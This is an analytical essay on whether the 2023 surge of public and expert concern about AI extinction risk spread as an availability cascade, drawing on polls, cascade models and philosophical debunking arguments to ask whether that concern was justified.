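# Whether AI risk beliefs that spread as a cascade in 2023 could be justified

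## Belief cascades and the rise of AI concern in 2023

During 2023 the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, spread from a small community of researchers and philosophers to newspapers, opinion polls and government policy. Some people who had long held the idea thought the world was finally noticing a real danger, while critics thought it was panicking. It was also possible to agree partly with both views. Late that year, for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writing had done much to start the discussion, worried that the concern might go too far.

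Arguments about this rise in expressed concern (the "2023 surge") tend to conflate how the belief spread with whether the people who adopted it had good reason to. Readers need a few terms from social science to follow the first question and a few from philosophy to follow the second.

### Three kinds of cascade

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) distinguishes two ways a belief can gain support because it is already popular, and describes what happens when they combine.

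An informational cascade starts when people with little first-hand knowledge of a matter adopt the view that others seem to hold. For example, two passengers at a railway station hear a garbled announcement and cross to platform 4. A third thought she heard "platform 2", but she assumes the other two heard something, so she crosses too. A fourth now sees three people on platform 4, but he cannot infer from the third passenger's crossing what she heard. Economists who model cascades use the term only for this situation, in which people rationally follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests, so their choices add no new information. They call the half-heard announcement a private signal, meaning evidence that doesn't come from other people's opinions. Kuran and Sunstein point out that joining a cascade is not irrational, and that people with good private information may not join.

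In a reputational cascade, people agree with others to gain their approval. For example, when a manager unveils a new company logo and the first two colleagues to speak praise it, the rest praise it too because nobody wants to be the one who hates it. They don't think the first two know more about logos. Their stated opinions converge, even if their private opinions don't change at all.

Kuran and Sunstein call the two processes working together an "availability cascade". It depends on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Suppose a burglar breaks into one house on a quiet street. The neighbours discuss it in their group chat, then start reporting unfamiliar vans. Each message makes another burglary seem more likely, and the two residents who think the fear is overblown keep quiet to avoid looking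 callous. After two weeks, the neighbours believe there is a crime wave, though only one house has been burgled.

A conspicuous event usually sets off a cascade, and some people try to start one on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call these people availability entrepreneurs and allow that their motives may be selfish, altruistic or mixed. Cascades can also stay local, inside one town or one circle of activists. In 2023, researchers, officials and the general public all became more vocal about AI within months of each other, but a cascade in one of these groups would not establish that the others had one too.

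### Credence, justification and accuracy

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone with a 10% credence that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is unlikely but possible. A belief or credence is justified when the person's evidence supports it, and accurate when it fits the facts.

A belief can be justified without being true, or true without being justified. A woman who takes an umbrella because a reliable forecast gave a 90% chance of rain is justified in expecting rain, even if the day stays dry. Her neighbour, who takes one because he dreamt of a flood, would not be justified even if it rained.

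Accuracy is also harder to check for a credence than for a yes-or-no belief. One dry day does not refute a 90% forecast of rain, but an observer can check whether it rains about nine times in ten over many such forecasts. Human extinction has no past trials to check against and would leave nobody to check the forecast afterward, so much of the dispute about 2023 has to be about what evidence people had at the time. That evidence can include other people's opinions. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never read a study of it, but their belief is still justified.

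### The events of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022, putting AI in front of a mass audience. On 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI.

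On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies. The Conversation's *AI is an existential threat – just not the way you think* placed the peak of worry in May. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the statement within days, saying his government was looking at the matter very carefully. On 1 and 2 November, he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

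People noticed at the time how quickly concern about AI spread. In an article that OODA Loop summarised, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven wrote that in six months the talk had gone from chatbots producing comic sea shanties to AI causing human extinction. He also wrote that a view once thought extreme had become a mainstream talking point and had the attention of world leaders.

### How far public opinion moved

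Three series of polls cover the period, and each measured something different. Pew Research Center asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the full series of results. In Britain, YouGov has asked people since 2016 to choose up to three causes most likely to lead to human extinction, and its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) tracks how many chose robots or AI. In the third series, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported the result of a further round in late 2024.

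| Year | US: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Britain: AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | US: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 5% | – |
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 7% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 17% | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 36% |
| 2025 | 50% | – | – |
| 2026 | 52% | – | – |

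The first column rises once, by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, and then levels off. Most of that rise was matched by a drop in the share who felt equally concerned and excited, from 46% to 36%, while the share who felt more excited fell from 15% to 10%. But Pew's question is about daily life, and a person can be more concerned than excited because of jobs or deepfakes without thinking about extinction.

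The British series is more relevant. AI was the only cause of extinction that more people chose in 2023 than in February 2022, though it still trailed far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). The share of Britons who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten. Support for action rose much more, with 64% now wanting the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points on the year before.

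The third series has no reading from before GPT-4, so it cannot measure the rise at all. It does record a decline afterwards, of about ten points by the end of 2024. There are reasons not to lean on its levels. In April 2023, according to YouGov, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did, which suggests that many respondents will call themselves concerned about any extinction a pollster puts to them. A contributor to the online discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* objected that the wording is ambiguous, since an answer may or may not reflect how probable the person thinks the outcome is. A concerned answer, in other words, is not a credence. YouGov also draws its respondents from a panel that anyone can sign up to. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, refused to use polls of that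 type, and gave a startling example of what can go wrong: one opt-in poll found 20% of Americans under 30 agreeing that the Holocaust is a myth, where Pew's randomly recruited panel found 3%. Changes within one series are safer than levels, provided the pollster keeps the method and the question fixed. (Pew, for its part, worded its question a little differently in 2021.)

Concern about AI persisted in late 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, taken at the end of September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose "too quickly". Roser compared five random-sample US surveys and found more negative than positive views in each, though the size of the gap depended a good deal on whether the pollster offered a middle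 answer.

Concern about AI fluctuated between 2023 and that point. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten US adults that year thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction rose again after March 2025. The later growth in concern was politically uneven, unlike the original surge. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among American liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

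The highest figure in circulation comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found 73% of Americans somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The 27-point gap between this figure and the 46% of April 2023 can't be read as a rise in concern, because "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of", and the two pollsters find their respondents in different ways.

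### Who called it a panic

Critics liked to call the alarm a "panic". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about how the press covers technology, used the word as early as April 2023 in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, where she described an "out-of-control panic" that prestige newspapers had taken over from the tabloids. She concluded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gained from frightening talk because it advertised the power of his product, and that for some campaigners the alarm was itself the product. The people she describes are availability entrepreneurs, though she doesn't use the term. She also concluded that the pause letter gave no evidence for an unprecedented existential risk from advanced language models. This second conclusion concerns the case for the belief, so whether it is correct doesn't depend on whether anyone profited from the alarm.

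Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* later described how coverage "snowballed" into a competition for headlines, up to a *Time* magazine cover that June with the words "The End of Humanity". Kuran and Sunstein also use "snowballing" as a name for a cascade. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* applied the term "technopanic", an exaggerated public fear of a new technology, and blamed news media for giving existential risk most of the attention, but granted that many critics of AI had been level-headed in their arguments. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, likened the extinction talk to ghost stories. Before the surge, a 2019 study by Neri and Cozman, cited in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), had already argued that fear of existential risk from AI may owe more to what experts say than to any actual incident.

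The best-known version came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a long essay on the website of his firm, a16z, on 6 June 2023 (Guzman 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He called the mood a "full-blown moral panic about AI" and defined a moral panic as a social contagion. Andreessen conceded that there can be something to be concerned about even when there is a panic, but he said that a moral panic is irrational by nature. That claim is much stronger than anything in Kuran and Sunstein, where people in an informational cascade behave sensibly. He also accepted that impugning motives was not enough, and he argued against the predictions of disaster themselves, saying that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own, and that the people making the predictions offer no testable hypothesis.

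In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen praises Kuran and Sunstein's article as the most important idea he has met in twenty years and applies it to news media, politicians, activists and start-up founders, but he does not mention AI. Anyone who wants to cite him for the view that AI concern was an availability cascade has to combine this essay with his separate essay on AI, a connection he does not make. He also insists that nobody can judge a topic's importance from the presence or size of a cascade, so the essay cannot support the claim that AI risk is unimportant because concern about it spread in one.

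Other observers credited the technology. The British pollsters attributed the sudden rise in their series to the maturing of programs like ChatGPT as well as to the warnings and headlines. Perhaps more telling, some critics of the May statement also acknowledged that AI had advanced. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered no, arguing that other harms from AI were more urgent and that the industry leaders who had signed the statement stood to gain power from the rules they were proposing. Yet they also wrote that 2023 had seen a leap in AI capabilities, and that this had perhaps raised the probability of some future system going rogue and wiping out humanity. On their account, there was something new to react to, even if the reaction focused on the wrong priority.

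A steep rise in a poll could come from people judging independently or from people following one another. In a town of 1,000 adults, Pew's 14-point rise would mean 140 more concerned people. All 140 might have tried GPT-4, or read what it could do, and reached their own conclusions, or five might have done so and the other 135 followed them. The poll result would be the same, but 140 separate judgements would be far stronger evidence than five that others followed. The actual public was surely a mixture of the two, which is hard to separate because much of that spring's news consisted of other people's opinions. GPT-4 gave people evidence about the technology, while the open letters and, in part, Hinton's resignation showed them what others thought. AI researchers, whom other surveys cover, had better private signals than the public, but they also read the open letters.

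Did the people who became more worried about catastrophic AI risk in 2023 have evidence that supported their new credences? Was their level of concern too high, too low or about right for the actual risk?

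## What calling a belief a cascade does and does not show

Critics who called the 2023 surge a panic usually had other reasons for doubting the danger too. But the label is persuasive even without them, because a belief that people copied from one another sounds like a belief with nothing behind it. Written out in full, the argument from "cascade" to "mistake" has four premises and a conclusion:

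1. In 2023 people came to believe that AI might cause a catastrophe because other people already believed it.
2. A belief that spreads in this way would have spread whether or not it was true.
3. If a person would have held a belief whether or not it was true, she has no justification for it.
4. An unjustified belief is false.
5. So it is false that AI might cause a catastrophe.

Premise 4 is wrong, because an unjustified belief can still turn out true, as when it rains on someone who expected rain because of a dream. The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe it as confusing the context of discovery (how somebody hit on an idea) with the context of justification (what supports it). The chemist August Kekulé said he arrived at the ring shape of the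 benzene molecule after a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists judge the ring shape by the chemical evidence, and a daydream neither supports nor refutes it.

True beliefs have social histories too. The sociologist David Bloor, whose "symmetry thesis" appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, wanted scholars to explain scientists' beliefs by social factors whether the beliefs were true or false. Some of Bloor's allies went on to question objective truth, but explaining beliefs socially doesn't require that. A historian could trace the acceptance of continental drift through friendships, conferences and careers without casting doubt on whether the continents moved.

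Without premise 4, the argument can still reach the weaker conclusion that the people who became worried in 2023 were not justified. That charge is more serious, and naming a fallacy is not enough to dismiss it.

### Debunking arguments

An explanation of where a belief came from sometimes also gives a reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case in which he thinks Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains and supports his belief. By contrast, "you just believe that because you grew up in Texas" gives a cause that is usually not a reason. "You just believe AI is dangerous because everyone around you does" is harder to classify, because the opinion of the people around you is a reason if they know something about AI, and they may not.

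A debunking argument combines a premise about what caused a belief with a premise that this cause is a poor guide to the truth. It concludes that the belief loses the support it seemed to have. The best-known examples concern evolution and morality. People feel special duties to their own children, and natural selection would have given them that feeling whether or not any such duties exist. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examined what these arguments assume and found that anyone who uses evolution to discredit a few moral judgements has to deal with a parallel argument that threatens to discredit the rest.

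The cascade argument is hard to limit to beliefs about AI risk, since it would also discredit people who take it on others' word that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who uses the argument to debunk AI risk beliefs therefore needs a way to tell harmful influences from harmless ones.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls an influence irrelevant when it has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. Cohen was later disturbed to notice that philosophers of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction about language if they had studied at Oxford and to reject it if they had studied at Harvard, although both groups knew the same arguments. But every belief has some irrelevant influence in its history, so having one cannot be enough to undermine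 a belief.

Vavova then imagines an experiment in which participants watch a short video and read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. Afterwards the experimenter tells them that the video shown to half of them contained hidden images that primed them to find the data convincing, and that everyone in that half was convinced. A participant who was convinced now has a 50% chance of having been primed. She can't dismiss this by reasoning that pet therapy does work, so she must have been in the half that wasn't primed. The experimenter could have been primed too, but the experimenter has no evidence of this and can keep her beliefs.

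Vavova concludes from such cases that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must revise a belief unless they can independently show that they are *not* mistaken, because it would require them to revise almost every belief.

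Her principle works better as premise 3. Under it, a person who became worried about AI in 2023 can keep her belief without proving that copying played no part, but she has to revise it if she learns something comparable to the experimenters' letter, such as that the friend whose warnings convinced her had read only the headlines.

Premise 2 is also too strong, because an informational cascade is not cut off from the truth as a hidden image is. The first people in it act on their private signals, and everyone who follows inherits whatever information those signals held. Only the later signals are wasted. *The Independence Thesis in Practice* (Rich and Liu 2024) describes a restaurant that became popular because a few bogus reviews led people to try it first. That cascade has no connection to the food. If the first reviewers had eaten there, the crowd would be some evidence that the food was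 good, though weaker evidence than its size suggests. Whether the 2023 beliefs were justified therefore depends a good deal on what the people who spoke out early knew. Hinton and Bengio knew a great deal about the technology, although knowing how a technology works doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophes.

White doubts that irrelevant influences on a belief give any independent reason to question it. On his view, Cohen should be troubled because able philosophers at Harvard disagree with him. Vavova replies that disagreement is only one kind of evidence of error, and that people who learned a dictator had brainwashed the whole population should worry even if nobody disagreed with them. If White is right, calling AI risk beliefs a cascade gives the people who held them no reason for doubt beyond what they already knew in 2023, which was that well-informed people disputed the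 danger. On Vavova's view, the way a belief spread can count against it, but the critic has to supply the details of how it spread.

### What is left after a belief is debunked

A successful debunking argument removes one source of support for a belief. The believer then has to adopt the credence that her remaining evidence supports, which may be high or low. Three invented people considering the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century illustrate this.

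A civil servant has a credence of 4%, based on her own reading, and raises it to 20% when she sees the open letters of 2023. If she then learns that nearly all the signatories were copying one another, she should go most of the way back to 4%. An engineer also reaches 20%, but after months of testing GPT-4 and before reading any of the letters. If she learns about the copying, she should stay at roughly 20%. A columnist has stayed at 1% throughout, only because everyone he respects finds the idea silly. If he discovers that none of them has ever looked into it, he loses his reason for the 1%, and the rest of his evidence may justify a higher figure. Vavova's principle allows all three outcomes, since she says confidence may rise, fall or stay the same depending on the details.

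The columnist's 1% is a claim about the world just as 20% is, and it can spread by copying too, although a low credence can seem like the default once the alarm is removed. Most of the Britons who left AI off their list of likely causes of extinction in early 2022 had probably never thought about it, and some will have picked up from others the idea that it was science fiction. They may still have been right not to worry. But a critic who discounts the alarm of 2023 because people copied it also has to discount complacency that people copied.

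*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) points out that people often reject what others tell them by attributing a bias to the speaker. Experts are not exempt from bias either. When Sunstein published a book blaming cognitive and social mechanisms for inflated public fears, *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) objected that he had left out culture. It argued that people tend to form perceptions of risk that fit their view of how society should be, and that this helps to explain disagreement among experts as well as among the public.

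A critic can infer from a belief's origin that it is false only if the process that produced it favours false beliefs. For example, if a friend picks the losing team nine weeks out of ten, his pick is evidence that the team will lose. Jong and Visala consider debunking arguments that posit a process of this kind. Copying does not generally favour false beliefs, and in the standard laboratory version of a cascade the group ends up right more often than wrong.

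### What Kuran and Sunstein say about rationality and benefit

Kuran and Sunstein, who coined the term "availability cascade", are much less hostile to such cascades than many people who use the term. They reason that people often know little about the size of a risk and stand to gain by letting others guide them. They also don't think it irrational to care about one's reputation, and they call complete indifference to it a mark of sociopathy.

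The availability heuristic is the only part of their account that they set apart from ordinary rational choice. It is a sensible shortcut for people with limited time, but it can produce systematic and lasting errors, and people seem to use it more than perfectly rational people would. Someone who wants to call the 2023 surge irrational could therefore start with this heuristic, but would have to show that people's sense of danger came from how often they heard about AI catastrophe, not from anything they learned about AI.

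Kuran and Sunstein also write that availability campaigns often bring social benefits by "overcoming public torpor" and starting debates about problems people have long left alone. Their examples of availability cascades include McCarthyism, but also the struggle for black civil rights and campaigns against smoking, which does cause cancer. They mention corporate campaigners who publicise huge punitive damages awards to build support for legal reform, and add in a footnote that they don't mean to suggest these campaigners' concerns are unjustified.

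They also worry that a cascade can keep a false belief going indefinitely. Politicians who respond to it may pass wasteful or even harmful laws, and people with doubts may keep them to themselves, so that the public hears only one side. They think much of this happened after the chemical-waste scare at Love Canal, New York. Their remedies include peer review and cost-benefit analysis, which are meant to ensure that a government under popular pressure acts because the underlying problem is serious. Examining the risk itself in this way while a cascade is under way would be pointless if the existence of the cascade had already settled how serious the risk was.

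### Statements made for approval

Informational and reputational cascades can produce the same public statements, but those statements differ in value as evidence. A statement that a speaker may have made only for approval is weaker evidence of what the speaker has found out.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an observer has a 10% credence that AI poses a serious danger, and a researcher under no social pressure would sign a warning with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. The ratio is 3, and her signature should raise the observer's credence to 25%. Now suppose everyone in her department expects her to sign, so the probabilities rise to 90% and 80%. The ratio drops to about 1.1, and her signature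 should raise the observer's credence only to about 11%.

A statement is stronger evidence when there is pressure against making it. A researcher who would lose her colleagues' respect by signing might have a 20% chance of signing if the danger were real and a 2% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which raises the observer's credence to 53%.

It is unclear which way social pressure ran in 2023. In 2019, the view that AI might cause human extinction seemed extreme, so a researcher who held it had a reason to keep quiet. By the summer of 2023, the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement about extinction, and she could voice the view without embarrassment. In some circles she might have felt she had to. The surge in expressed concern could therefore include old private opinions that had become safe to voice, as well as new ones voiced to fit in. Kuran and Sunstein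 count the sudden fall of communism as a cascade, and many citizens under communism had also long hidden what they thought. Confidential surveys help to separate privately held opinions from those voiced to fit in, because a respondent gains no approval from an answer that nobody can trace to her.

### Justified followers in a badly informed group

Even if a cascade was purely informational and everyone in it was sincere, that does not settle whether each follower is justified, whether the group's belief is justified, or whether the belief is true. Rich and Liu describe a game economists use in the laboratory that shows how much the answers to these three questions can differ.

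The experimenter picks one of two urns at random. Two thirds of the balls in the white urn are white, and two thirds of those in the black urn are black. Each player in turn draws a ball, looks at it privately, puts it back and announces to the others which urn she thinks it is. A white ball doubles the odds that the urn is the white one, and a black ball halves them.

If the first two players draw white balls, both say "white", and the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of white. The third player draws a black ball, which lowers the odds to 2 to 1, so she is still right to say "white". But she would have said the same if she had drawn a white ball, so the others learn nothing from her announcement. The fourth and fifth players are then in the same position as she was. The table compares three ways the draws could go, and all five players say "white" in each.

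| Balls drawn, in order | Fifth player's justified credence in the white urn | Credence that all five balls together support |
|---|---|---|
| white, white, white, white, white | 89% | 97% |
| white, white, white, black, black | 67% | 67% |
| white, white, black, black, black | 67% | 33% |

Here, a group's belief counts as justified if its members' combined evidence supports it. In the last row, every player has made the best guess she could, but the group's belief that the urn is white is unjustified because the five balls together favour the black urn by 2 to 1. The belief may still be true, since the urn will be white one time in three. An outsider who hears five people say "white" cannot tell which row describes them.

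The group would do better if the third player announced the colour of her own ball whatever the others had said. In Rich and Liu's simulation of the game with ten players, this lowered her own chance of being right from 74% to 67% and raised that of the last two players from 79% to 82%. They compare her to someone who cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone gains if all make a sacrifice but each is better off letting others make it. Real people make the sacrifice fairly often. In one experiment that Rich and Liu cite, players whose own ball conflicted with the total evidence followed their own ball 26% of the time. In another, professional traders declined to start a cascade more often than students did (51% against 39%) and earned about as much. This bears on premise 1 because it suggests that even an apparent cascade contains some independent judgement.

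Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, proved that individual and group success can also diverge among researchers who share all their results. In their model, scientists repeatedly choose which of several theories to test, and a method succeeds if it leads them to the best theory in the long run. One method is to test the most successful theory so far, with occasional tests of a random alternative that become rarer as results come in. A lone scientist who uses a version of this method will eventually find the best theory, but in a group, the volume of shared results can make everyone stop exploring too early and settle on an inferior one. By contrast, a scientist who keeps returning to her favourite theory may never find the best one if she works alone, but a group of such scientists will find it as long as each theory is some member's favourite.

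Mayo-Wilson and colleagues model what scientists do over an unlimited time, so their theorems don't describe a few months of public alarm. They do show that we can't simply infer how well a group reasons from how well its members reason, or the reverse. If AI researchers followed one another in 2023, that would be a fault in how the field formed its opinion, but any particular researcher might still have believed what her evidence supported. A field full of careful people can also reach a wrong conclusion. Having them all work alone wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since people with the same training can make the same mistake separately. *Value of independence between experts* argues that no purely formal proof could show more autonomous experts to be more reliable, and that the benefit of independence comes from testing a hypothesis from a wide range of critical viewpoints.

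### When the label is a defeater

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the support a belief had. Whether "that belief spread as a cascade" is a defeater depends on who hears it, and four questions, asked in order, should decide whether it is one for a given person.

1. Does her credence rest on other people's opinions? If what she knows at first hand supports the same figure, the label changes nothing.
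2. Does she have good reason, independent of her views on AI, to think that those people were copying or seeking approval? A bare possibility isn't enough.
3. Had she already allowed for it? Someone who assumed from the start that most signatories of a letter were following a few prominent ones learns nothing new.
4. What does her remaining evidence support? She should move to that figure, whichever direction it lies in.

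The civil servant who went from 4% to 20% lacks the first-hand knowledge that the first question tests for, so calling the belief a cascade could matter to her. If she has only heard a columnist use the word "panic", she can leave her credence alone for now. If she has seen emails in which signatories admit that they never read the arguments, and she had counted each of them as a separate judgement, she has to lower it. Often her evidence will fall in between, such as a plausible report that many people signed in a hurry. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls such situations "gray cases", in which what a person has learned is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. It does give her a reason to investigate, and she could start by finding out which signatories had studied the question before anyone asked them to sign.

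## Fixing the claim and the standard of judgement

Suppose the civil servant finishes her enquiries and settles on a credence of 10%. To call that too high, a critic has to know which claim she is 10% sure of and what her credence should have been. Similarly, nobody can judge whether the 2023 surge overshot without specifying whose belief is in question, which claim it concerns and which baseline to use. A baseline is the standard for judging whether a level of concern is too high, too low or right.

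### Whose belief, and in which claim

The public, AI researchers and officials began 2023 with different beliefs and different information. The public's credence could have ended up too high while officials' ended up too low. Averages can mislead even within one group. If half the staff of a ministry have a credence of 1%, the other half have 9%, and the evidence supports 5%, the average is exactly right although everyone in the ministry is wrong.

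People who talked about "AI risk" in 2023 could have had any of these claims in mind:

- AI will cause human extinction by 2100.
- Within a few years, people will use AI to do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- AI capabilities will grow rapidly.
- Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

A person can consistently assign a 90% probability to rapid growth, 50% to serious misuse and 1% to extinction, and her estimate may be too high for one and too low for another. The May 2023 statement's claim about a global priority is a recommendation, so it has no probability of coming true. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign the statement, because a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the signatory thought extinction likely.

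The claim must also be worded precisely. "Serious harm" needs a threshold and a date, both fixed before anyone looks at what happened, or both sides will be able to say they were right. Three groups, four claims and the four baselines below give 48 versions of the question. One is "At the end of 2023, was the typical AI researcher's credence in human extinction from AI by 2100 higher than the evidence then available supported?" That is hard to answer, but it is specific enough that two people arguing about it would be arguing about the same thing.

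### Four baselines

The eventual outcome is the only baseline that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It works well for claims that will be settled soon, such as the one about capability growth, but poorly for extinction by 2100, because the answer would come decades too late. Taken literally, it also makes every credence between 0% and 100% wrong, because an event either happens or doesn't. If humanity survives, for example, even a 1% credence in extinction was too high.

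Concern can also change the outcome. If the alarm of 2023 leads to precautions that prevent a disaster, it will look exaggerated afterwards because it worked. But precautions can also increase the risk. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators worldwide shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

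A second baseline is the credence that the evidence supported in 2023. This is the fair one for judging people, since comparing their credence with it tests only whether they were justified. But nobody can look the figure up. The engineer who tested GPT-4 for months had different evidence from the civil servant who read the letters, so the right figure differs between them. Careful people may also weigh the same evidence differently. If the evidence supported anything from 1% to 15%, a person who went from 2% to 10% did not overshoot. Anyone judging from 2026 also has to set aside everything she has learned since 2023, which is hard to do.

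The advantage of using estimates by experts or forecasters is that they are dated numbers published before the outcome was known. But it is hard to choose whose estimates to use. AI researchers understand the technology and practised forecasters understand probabilities, and their estimates of extinction risk were far apart. Worse, the experts may have been part of the surge. If AI researchers followed one another from 2% to 10% and the public followed them, the public would count as tracking the risk when judged against the researchers' estimates, and the researchers could not, by definition, have overestimated it. An estimate from before the surge avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for GPT-4.

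The last baseline is the level of attention or policy that would be best given the stakes. A homeowner who insures against a 0.3% chance of fire isn't overreacting, and she doesn't need to believe her house will burn down. Governments have to decide how much to do, so this baseline is the closest to their problem. But applying it requires far more than a probability, including what precautions cost, whether they work and how much future generations matter. A false belief can also meet this baseline. If politicians will act only once voters think the risk is 30%, 30% might be the most useful level of public belief even if the evidence supports 5%.

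### A rise from 2% to 10%

Suppose the evidence of 2023 supported a 5% credence in some catastrophe, and a woman's credence rose that year from 2% to 10%. She overshot 5%, but whether she finished closer to it than she started depends on how one measures the distance.

In percentage points she was 3 away and is now 5 away. As odds, 2% is 1 to 49, 5% is 1 to 19 and 10% is 1 to 9. Measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, she was 0.95 away and is now 0.75 away, so she has moved closer. Log-odds are useful because evidence multiplies odds. Bringing her up from 2% to 5% would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, while a ratio of about 2.1 separates 5% from 10%. Percentage points make more sense if she spends in proportion to the risk. At £1 million per point, she used to spend £3 million too little and now spends £5 million too much.

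Squared error instead compares her credence with the outcome. It is the square of the gap between her credence and 1 if the catastrophe happens, or 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The rise in her credence reduces her error a good deal if the catastrophe happens and increases it slightly if it doesn't. If we weight the two cases by the 5% and 95% that the evidence supports, her expected error worsens slightly, from 0.0484 to 0.0500.

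Finally, a precaution that would certainly prevent the catastrophe is worth buying at any credence higher than its cost as a share of the damage. If it costs 4% of the damage, it is worth buying at the 5% credence the evidence supports. She would have refused it at her old credence of 2%, but buys it at her new credence of 10%. If it costs 7% of the damage, it is not worth buying at 5%, so she would have been right to refuse it at 2% and wastes money by buying it at 10%.

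| Measure | At 2% | At 10% | Effect of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 5% in percentage points | 3 | 5 | worse |
| Distance from 5% in log-odds | 0.95 | 0.75 | better |
| Squared error if the catastrophe happens | 0.9604 | 0.8100 | better |
| Squared error if it does not | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | worse |
| Decision on the precaution costing 4% | wrong | right | better |
| Decision on the precaution costing 7% | right | wrong | worse |

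A critic of the surge could quote the change in percentage points and a defender the change in log-odds, and both figures would be correct. Whoever judges the surge can prevent this by choosing the measure before seeing the figures and having a reason for the choice, such as the decision somebody has to make.

### Bostrom's optimal level of concern

In November 2023, Nick Bostrom told UnHerd, a British online magazine, that the discussion of AI risk had changed radically in six to twelve months. He thought this was mainly because of technical progress, since people had seen for themselves how much better each GPT model was than the last. He then said he had begun to worry slightly that the world might overshoot and become too concerned.

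He thought the optimal level of concern was still slightly higher than the current one, and that AI was more dangerous than most people had realised. He wanted concern to rise to the optimal level and "stop there". He worried that it might not stop, because people move in herds and could join "a big stampede to say negative things about AI". AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it, and this might lead to a permanent ban. He called this a "permafrost" and considered it unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier.

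*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a fuller transcript, in which Bostrom said that if the attitudes of the public and policymakers kept changing for several more years as they had in the last one, the world would pretty much arrive at a ban. He also compared public concern to a wrecking ball that nobody can control finely. The trend has not continued among the American public, at least on Pew's question, where concern has stayed roughly level since 2023.

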